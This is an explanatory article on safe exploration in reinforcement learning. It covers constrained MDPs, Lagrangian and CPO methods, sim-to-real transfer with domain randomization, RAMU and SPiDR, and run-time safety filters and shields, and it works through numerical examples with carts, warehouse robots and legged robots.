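# Safe exploration in real-world reinforcement learning: training in controlled environments and safeguards in deployment

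## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous outside the laboratory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it where scoring good behaviour is easier than writing down how to produce it, as in playing Go or keeping a legged robot upright. An agent has no score for an action it has never tried, so it must try some actions before anyone knows how they will turn out, and in the physical world a few of those will break equipment or hurt people. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs without doing such harm. Engineers usually let the agent make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator or laboratory, and put safeguards around it when it acts in the real world.

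### A robot that learns to walk

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram robot that illustrates each part of reinforcement learning. The robot has four legs with two motors each. At every time step the agent receives 24 numbers: the angle and speed of each of the eight joints, six readings from a motion sensor in the body, and two numbers for the direction of the goal relative to the robot's heading. These observations are the agent's view of the *state*, the full condition of the robot and its surroundings. The agent responds with an *action*, which is a target position for each of the eight joints. An overhead camera tracks the robot, and the *reward* is the distance it has moved in the wanted direction since the last time step. Moving backwards earns a negative reward, and moving sideways earns nothing.

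The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over time. Most formulas multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below one, so that distant rewards count for less. At the start, the policy produces no useful movement. To improve it, the agent needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Lupu and colleagues ran two very different learning algorithms on the physical robot, and each produced a competent walk from scratch in about an hour.

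The Ant robot can learn by trial and error because a bad action does it little harm. Its designers expected heavy wear from exploration and gave it 3D-printed legs that a laboratory can replace. A robot helicopter is at greater risk. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) warns that a helicopter learning to hover by ε-greedy exploration, which includes random moves, may crash constantly. More systematic exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that explores by following one coherent plan over many steps could do more damage than one making stray random moves. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.

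Much of the theory of exploration leaves out mistakes that cannot be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the standard guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy can reach any state from any other, so the system can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly back to its starting point after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before an ordinary exploration algorithm had explored much. By contrast, a person learning to fly a model helicopter starts by lifting it barely off the ground and setting it straight down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

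### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

"Safe" can describe the learning process or the policy it produces. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because an agent may crash a thousand times while learning a policy that never crashes. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* that SAC-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm, finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. Conversely, if a supervisor catches every bad action during training, training is safe, but the policy may fail once the supervisor leaves.

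For this reason, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) recommends reporting separately how well the final policy does its task, whether it respects the safety limits, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, the announcement of the accompanying test suite, illustrates the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

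When a policy learns in a simulator, a crash during training only wastes some computing time, so only the finished policy has to be safe. When it learns on a real machine, its behavior during training has to be safe too.

### The irreversible choice

However clever an agent is, it cannot be sure of learning safely in the real world without help. Suppose it faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to permanent ruin, and nothing in its observations or past experience distinguishes them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If either action is equally likely to be the ruinous one, the agent's first try leads to ruin half the time, whatever rule it uses to choose. Its probability of surviving ten such choices in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.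 If it refuses to choose, it survives, but it learns nothing about either action and never collects the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent adds up its rewards, so a high reward later can make up for a low one now. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead scores an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If any of these chances is zero, the whole product is zero, whatever the agent does later. Small risks also compound quickly. An agent with a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding it for 100 steps.

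Real hazards seldom arrive as coin tosses, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result related to this example in a far more general setting. The result covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible, from wherever they have ended up, in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. If the true environment offers no path to near-maximal reward for ever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction.

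The proof assumes an agent that must do well in every possible environment. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour 50 times and then gives it up for good. In one possible environment, everything has looked the same so far, but the 51st try gives maximal reward for ever. The agent has to allow for that environment, so it can never stop trying any behaviour. If one of those behaviours has a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

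An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee, but it may then miss something good. In an example from the same paper, a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. An unfamiliar action gives either nothing forever, or nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. Given the agent's initial beliefs, trying the unfamiliar action once at the start is worthwhile. After the action has failed at step 100, the agent puts the probability that it will never give a reward at 102/103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. From then on the agent takes 1/2 at each step and never finds out whether it could have had twice as much.

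The theorem applies to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, but engineers don't build helicopter controllers under that assumption. They already know that a crash will damage the helicopter and that repeated crashes won't lead to a reward. They can use this knowledge to prevent crashes, so the agent doesn't have to learn it through its own trials. García and Fernández make the same point without the mathematics. An agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid all harm without external knowledge.

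Three sources of that knowledge recur throughout the field:

- A simulator contains what engineers know about the physics of the task. They can also reset it after every crash, so inside it every mistake is recoverable.
- A trusted starting policy, taken from a hand-written controller or from an expert's demonstrations, gives the agent behaviour that already works. The winners of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started from copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them.
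- A human can demonstrate an action, veto one, or give help when the agent asks for it.

Simulators are inaccurate in places. A starting policy gives no guidance in states the demonstrators never visited, and further exploration leads to those states. Human oversight is also limited, because an agent may explore too often or too fast for people to judge every move, as Amodei and colleagues point out. Still, even a little prior knowledge can make exploration safer. They give the example of learning about tigers by buying either a tiger or a book about tigers, where very little prior knowledge is needed to see that the book is safer.

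### Two meanings of "safe"

Engineers also have to say what counts as safe, and the literature has two main answers. The first is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost *c*, which registers unsafe events, and a cost budget *d*. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

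$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many runs. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average total cost within the budget.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against simply subtracting a penalty from the reward for every violation. First, nobody can work out before training which size of penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the agent within its limits during training.

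The second answer is that failure must never happen. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, mark out a set of failure states *F* and require

$$\Pr[\,s_t\notin F\ \text{for all } t\,]=1 .$$

To avoid failure, an agent must also avoid states that make failure inevitable. For example, a car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The agent therefore has to remain in the *safe set*, the states from which some course of action avoids failure forever.

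A robot can meet the first definition of safety and still fail the second. Suppose a delivery robot collides with something once in every 1,000 episodes, and each collision has a cost of 1. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.001 per episode, so it is safe under a budget of 0.01. Yet over 10,000 episodes it will have about ten collisions, and the budget would allow a hundred. That may be acceptable if a collision scuffs a box, but not if it injures a pedestrian, in which case the robot fails the second definition.

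Moldovan and Abbeel note that the stricter requirement, if it demanded certainty, would forbid nearly everything, because in most environments some very unlikely sequence of events can always break the system. Oh and colleagues consider systems whose designers treat disturbances and modelling errors as unknown but bounded. "Never" then applies only within those bounds, for example while the wind stays below the strength the designers allowed for.

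A limit on the probability of any failure during an episode falls between the two. Mestres and colleagues stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. Suppose one robot has one collision in one episode out of 100, and another has ten collisions in one episode out of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.01 collisions per episode, but the first robot is ten times as likely to have a collision in a given episode.

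Moldovan and Abbeel defined an agent as safe if, whenever someone recalled it, it could get home with at least a chosen probability. This definition suits a helicopter or a planetary rover, but Ray and colleagues object that in many other tasks it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

All these definitions rely on people to name the failures correctly. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that designers may write an incomplete list of constraints, and that the constraints may stop being valid after deployment if the environment changes.

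### Mistakes in the laboratory, caution in the field

Yang and colleagues describe a two-stage approach. The agent first trains in a controlled environment, either a simulator or a laboratory, where unsafe actions do no serious harm but still produce a cost signal, so the agent can learn to recognize danger. It then moves to the real task, where violations are no longer allowed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted that practitioners could often rely on a hard-coded rule, such as one that makes a helicopter override its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. The paper therefore listed more general approaches. An agent could optimise for its worst outcomes as well as its average ones, or learn from demonstrations and stray only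 a little from them. It could also explore in simulation, learn about danger there, and then follow a more conservative policy in the real world.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests several ways an agent might explore cautiously. In *bounded exploration*, the agent experiments freely where even the worst action is recoverable, such as when a quadcopter is flying high enough for someone to rescue it. With *trusted policy oversight*, the agent may take any action from which a trusted policy could recover, so it may dive as long as there is time to pull out. Safety filters, which check each proposed action at run time, work on much the same principle. The paper also suggests having a human approve risky actions.

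Amodei and colleagues did not expect simulation to be enough by itself, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly and some real-world exploration would probably always remain. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory never contained, and that learned models often behave unpredictably there. Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators into the real world because people and other very complex systems are hard to simulate. In robotics, at least, training in simulation is still standard practice. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training on the hardware. How cautious an agent has to be after such a move depends on how inaccurate the simulator was, which cannot be measured by more practice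 inside the simulator.

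## Training in simulation while allowing for the simulator's errors

A learning algorithm must trade reward against cost to train a policy that respects a cost budget. It also has to leave a margin below the budget, because a policy that only just meets it in the simulator may exceed it on the real machine.

### A price on unsafe behaviour

One widely used method puts a price on cost. The price is called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ. The agent then maximises

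$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where *J*(π) is the policy's expected total reward, *C*(π) its expected total cost and *d* the budget. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget, but never drops below zero. The step size η sets how quickly it changes.

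Suppose the cost budget is 10, the multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 0.05. If the current policy has an average cost of 16, the new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.05 × (16 − 10) = 0.8. This increase can change the agent's behaviour. A shortcut that gains 3 units of reward and adds 5 units of cost was worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 under the old multiplier, but it is worth 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 under the new one, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the average cost then drops to 8, the multiplier falls to 0.7. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint, and designers don't have to guess it in advance.

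In Lagrangian methods, the penalty weight starts to rise only after the policy has exceeded its safety limit, and it can then rise too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the resulting swings cause violations during training. They made the weight respond to the current excess and to how fast unsafe behaviour is increasing or decreasing, as well as to the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings with a more elaborate controller, which has so far been tested only in simulation. The swings matter most on a real machine, where each rise in unsafe behaviour would mean more collisions or falls.

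*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. CPO runs the current policy and uses the data to estimate how small changes to it would alter reward and cost. The next policy must come from the *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. CPO picks the policy in this region with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget. It calculates the multipliers from scratch at each step, whereas the simpler method carries one multiplier forward and adjusts it. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a step to lower cost without regard to reward.

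The estimates come from states that the old policy visited, so the new policy may still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess:

$$C(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any single state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is loose unless the steps are tiny.

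CPO did far better than this worst case in simulation. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the ordinary multiplier method often corrected too much or too little. A four-legged robot trained with the ordinary method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. The same experiments support Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties. The four-legged robot's cost was enormous with a penalty of 1, and it never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

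Both methods control cost only in the environment where the agent trains. If that environment is a simulator, its errors carry over into the measured cost.

### The reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The gap comes partly from wrong parameter values, such as a friction value that is too high, and partly from mechanisms that the simulator leaves out, a distinction that *Physical AI* (2026) also draws. Simulators often leave out the battery, for example. When a real robot accelerates hard, the load lowers its battery's voltage, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy has learned to expect.

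Sensors and motors add further errors. Many simulators add the same kind of random noise to every sensor reading, but real noise varies with temperature, lighting and motion. Simulated motors usually respond without the lag of real ones. Safety features can also widen the gap between the simulator and the real robot. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls, or a routine that slows it to a stop when it loses communication, but seldom include these in the simulator, so the policy first encounters them on the real robot.

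Learning can make a small simulator error more serious. Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, which may include exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way can score very well in simulation but be dangerous to the robot and to people near it.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match, or by training a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions. They cannot close the gap completely, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that they don't need to. A policy can work in both if its behaviour does not depend much on the details that differ.

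### Domain randomization and the trouble with averages

Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random, to make it robust to errors in those parameters. For example, one simulated car may have a weak motor and another a strong one, so a policy that has to drive both cannot depend on the exact strength of either.

Someone has to choose what to vary in the simulator and by how much. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, note that experts set these ranges in practice, and that covering every parameter and environment would require too many resources. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, report that heavy randomization can destabilise training, so some researchers widen the variation gradually as the policy improves.

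When there is a cost budget, the usual version of domain randomization maximises the average reward over the simulators while keeping the average cost within the budget. A policy can meet this constraint and still exceed the budget in the real environment. Suppose engineers think a warehouse floor is equally likely to be dry or slippery, and build a simulator of each. A policy with an expected cost of 0 on the dry floor and 16 on the slippery one has an average cost of 8, which is within a budget of 10. But if the real floor is slippery, the robot's expected cost is 16 on every run.

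For a robot that stays in one building, the average reflects the engineers' uncertainty about the robot's working conditions rather than the conditions themselves. It would be a fair summary for a robot that worked on a new floor surface each day.

Averaging is not the only weakness. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, construct an example in which every simulator is slightly wrong in the same direction. An agent chooses between two actions and then stays for ever in one of two states. A "busy" state gives 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of cost at every step, and a "quiet" state gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, ending up in the busy state costs 9 in total. Numbers that fit their construction are:

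| Action | Chance of the busy state in every simulator | Expected cost in simulation | Chance of the busy state in reality | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

If the budget is 5.4, only the cautious action is safe in reality. Domain randomization picks the bold action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation. Reweighting the simulators would not help, since they all contain the same error.

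### Planning for bad cases

A *robust* CMDP accounts for the slippery floor by requiring the policy to stay within budget even in the worst model of a chosen set. In the warehouse, the worst cost is 16, which exceeds the budget. Finding a policy that meets this requirement is harder than solving an ordinary CMDP, partly because the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. For example, a weak motor may stop a robot from finishing its task, while a strong one makes it hit things harder.

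*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the calculations are often manageable if the set is *rectangular*, which means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. The worst case may then make the floor slippery in some places and dry in others, depending on which is worse for the robot there, even if the real floor is the same throughout. For sets that aren't rectangular, evaluating a policy's worst case is in general NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. The price method relies on strong duality, a mathematical property that lets a suitable price stand in for the constraint. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) avoids this method because strong duality fails in the robust setting.

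Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a less extreme approach called RAMU. Their agent trains in a single environment. Each time the agent moves from one state to the next, the algorithm generates five variations of that move by changing each part of it by a random amount of up to 20 percent. It ranks the five by the future cost they lead to and gives more weight to those with higher costs. With the settings in their experiments, the variation with the highest cost gets about 46 percent of the weight and the one with the lowest gets about 6 percent. The algorithm treats reward the same way, giving the most weight to the variations that lead to the least reward.

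RAMU applies this weighting at every step rather than to total costs, but the warehouse example still illustrates its effect. With only two cases, the same formula gives the slippery floor 77 percent of the weight. This makes the weighted cost 12.4, which exceeds the policy's budget of 10.

Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated tasks, then tested the policies in versions of those tasks with altered physics. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second learned policy occasionally replaces the agent's action with a harmful one. The table gives reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained learning.

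| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, relevant parameter varied | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomization worked well when the designers varied the parameter that later changed, and hardly at all when they varied a different one. RAMU did not require the designers to know which parameter would change, but it still exceeded the budget in a fifth of the tests. Its robustness proof covers only different weightings of the variations the designers generated, and a real robot may behave in ways that none of those variations include.

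### SPiDR: a charge for disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the randomized simulators and adds a safety margin that varies from state to state. As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \overline{C}_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{D}(\pi).$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. In the second, *D̄* measures how far the simulators' predictions of the next state are from what really happens, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. *L* is the most that expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors at many time steps add up.

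Suppose a policy has an average simulated cost of 8, with γ = 0.9 and *L* = 0.5, so the multiplying factor is 4.5. If *D̄* is 0.4, the real cost is at most 8 + 1.8 = 9.8, which is within a budget of 10. If *D̄* is 0.5, the bound rises to 10.25, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to stay within budget. With γ = 0.99, the factor would be 49.5, so even slight mismatches matter over long tasks.

Computing *D̄* requires data from the real system, so SPiDR replaces it with a measure of how much the simulators' predictions differ, which engineers can compute in simulation. Each simulator predicts the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm computes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state and adds the variances. For example, the variance is zero if three simulators all predict a speed of 1.0, and about 0.11 if they predict 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4.

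Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators with random physical parameters, and run the current policy in each.
2. At every time step, give the same state and action to *n* further simulators and measure their disagreement, *v*.
3. Replace the cost *c* with the penalised cost *c* + β*v*, where β is a weight that the engineers choose.
4. Pass the rewards and penalised costs to any constrained learner, such as one that uses a multiplier.

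In the warehouse, the policy had an average cost of 8. If the simulators disagree enough about its movements to add a penalty of more than 2, the total exceeds the budget of 10, and the agent has to find a policy with more predictable effects. The penalty can reduce performance, because some of the behaviour the agent gives up may have been safe in reality.

### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

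As and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation, then gave each policy five real-world trials on a remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions brought larger penalties. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and was penalized whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where its legs may hit each other.

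SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget on both the car and the Go1, while policies from plain domain randomization far exceeded it on both machines despite meeting it in simulation. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward because they drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the Go1, policies from both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the robot. SPiDR also kept the Go1 within budget when used with a different learning algorithm.

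On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in about 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. Because RAMU trained in a single simulated environment and SPiDR in many, this result does not show that penalizing disagreement is better than giving more weight to bad cases. As and colleagues suggest that this difference in training was probably the main reason for the falls, and that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better. On four simulated benchmark tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

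A simpler alternative is to train with a cost budget below the permitted level and keep the difference as a margin. As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but not to the permitted level, and the learner never met the budget of 0 even in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same caution in every state, including those the simulator predicts well.

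As and colleagues varied the number of simulators used to measure disagreement from 1 to 128 in three simulated tasks. With 8 or more, the policies stayed within budget in all three tasks, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. A single simulator gives no protection because the variance of one prediction is zero.

The weight β is harder to set. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and engineers must judge that from what they know about the simulator. The final weight therefore depends partly on data from the real robot, even though the policies learn only in simulation. Five or ten trials are also weak evidence of a policy's safety over years of use, a problem that *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime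 Validity* (2026) addresses.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Disagreement is a good warning only if the simulators disagree where they are wrong. Suppose the real warehouse has a wet patch, and every simulator models the floor there as dry, with the same grip. They all predict the same movement, so the variance is zero and so is the penalty, however large β is. The robot learns to cross the patch at full speed, and adding more simulators with the same error would not change that.

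SPiDR's main safety theorem avoids this problem only because its penalty uses the true mismatch between simulators and reality. A separate theorem links that mismatch to the disagreement that the algorithm measures. It assumes *non-degenerate variance*, which requires the predicted next states to have at least some minimum spread for every state and action. This excludes the wet patch, where the spread is zero. In the proof, halving the minimum spread doubles the factor by which the disagreement must be multiplied.

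The theorem also assumes a *mild sim-to-real gap*, meaning that the real system behaves much like the mixture of simulators. This assumption also fails on the wet patch if the robot skids in a way that is impossible in every simulator.

As and colleagues consider the minimum spread a mild requirement, because real systems are noisy. But noise can satisfy the assumption even when it doesn't track the simulator's error. If engineers add the same random jitter to every prediction, the variance is positive everywhere but no higher on the wet patch than on dry floor. The penalty then works like a smaller budget, which was not enough on the real car. Safety would depend on the gap being small and β being large enough to cover it.

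SPiDR nevertheless coped with some errors shared by all the training simulators in experiments. In a simulated version of the car task, the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them and a more detailed motor. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within budget. Plain domain randomization still failed after As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The other five simulated tasks also contained shared errors, and SPiDR stayed within budget in all of them. In one, where the agent had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, every training simulator used the same pole length and the test used others.

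The likely explanation is that different errors tend to matter in the same states. None of the car simulators modelled tyre forces, but they differed in other ways, and those differences probably matter most when the car is moving fast, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Measurements from the pole task fit this explanation. The simulators' predictions differed more when the cart pushed harder, and most when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors grow quickly. A policy that avoids states where their predictions differ is also less exposed to errors that the simulators share.

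Some hazards appear in states that are easy to predict. Yu and Liu, who tested a wheeled robot with a broken axle on snow, mud and wet grass, point out that a fault nobody modelled can invalidate the guarantees of robust training. An axle can also break while a robot is rolling slowly across a level floor, where simulators that model the axle as intact would make nearly identical predictions.

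## Safety filters that check each action at run time

Even a carefully trained policy may choose a dangerous action once it controls a real machine. A *safety filter* checks each action just before the machine carries it out, and changes the action if it is too dangerous. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that designs from several branches of engineering share one scheme:

1. The policy proposes an action.
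2. A monitor works out whether the machine could still avoid failure after taking it.
3. If it could, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise the filter corrects the action, or replaces it with one from a fallback policy.

The policy can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback and the model of the machine they are based on. Engineers can also change the policy without changing the filter.

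### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is rolling at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.3 m away. The brakes can slow the cart at 2 m/s², and the policy chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The only failure is hitting the wall.

A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a collision would intervene too late. The cart covers 0.2 m per step and needs 1 m to stop, but coasting would pass the check until the wall was 0.2 m away. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this kind of delayed danger as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call a state irrecoverable if failure is already inevitable.

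The monitor therefore has to compare the distance to the wall, *d*, with the distance the cart needs to stop. At speed *v* and with braking power *b*, the cart can avoid the wall as long as

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The monitor applies this test to the state that each action would lead to 0.1 seconds later.

| Proposed action | New speed | Distance left | Stopping distance | Distance to spare | Decision |
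|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.8 m/s | 1.11 m | 0.81 m | 0.30 m | Allowed |
| Coast | 2.0 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.00 m | 0.10 m | Allowed |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 2.1 m/s | 1.095 m | 1.1025 m | −0.0075 m | Refused |

If the cart coasts, the filter has to apply the brakes at the next control step, because coasting a second time would leave 0.9 m, less than the 1 m the cart needs.

The states that satisfy the inequality form the cart's *safe set*. Hsu and colleagues use the term for any set of failure-free states that some policy can keep the machine inside forever. A machine has many such sets, and some are of little use. The states in which the cart stands still in front of the wall form a safe set, but the cart can only stay in it by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto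 a moderately busy highway.

The inequality describes the largest safe set, which contains every state from which the cart can avoid the wall. A filter that uses this set can interfere as little as possible, because it only has to change actions that would take the machine out of the set. At 1.3 m from the wall, it could let the cart accelerate at up to about 0.93 m/s². Most filters use a smaller set because the largest one is hard to compute.

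The cart's *fallback policy* is to brake as hard as it can. A fallback policy only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be much simpler than the policy it replaces. Industrial safety standards similarly require an automated system to detect when it is approaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and then to start a controlled fallback that brings it to a state of minimal risk (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026, *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*).

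The filter's safety depends on an accurate model of the cart. Suppose the brakes have worn and can slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s². The cart now needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s, so at 1.3 m from the wall it can no longer stop in time. The filter still uses the original braking rate, calculates that there is 0.3 m to spare, and lets the cart coast for another step. Even if the cart then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

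Engineers can protect the cart against this by designing the filter for the worst brakes they expect. The filter would then require 1.33 m at this speed and start braking earlier, which makes the cart slower even when its brakes are good. Hsu and colleagues call a guarantee *robust* if it holds in the worst case the designers allow for, and *probabilistic* if it accepts a small chance of failure. They consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car, where rare events can matter most.

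### Shields computed from a finite model

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute in advance from a model with a finite number of states and actions. For the cart, they could divide the distance to the wall into cells and the speed into bands, then list the safe actions for each combination, which the shield looks up at run time. For safety, they have to round distances down and speeds up, so a coarser model makes the shield stricter. With cells 0.3 m wide, a cart 1.1 m from the wall counts as 0.9 m away, and the shield blocks the coasting that the exact calculation allows.

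In many tasks, every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore designed shields that allow a small probability of failure. They define an action's risk as the probability that the machine eventually fails if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s').$$

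Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and *p*<sub>min</sub>(*s′*) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from *s′*. For example, suppose coasting takes the cart onto dry track 90 percent of the time and onto ice 10 percent of the time. If the safest policy always avoids the wall on dry track but fails 40 percent of the time on ice, the risk of coasting is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

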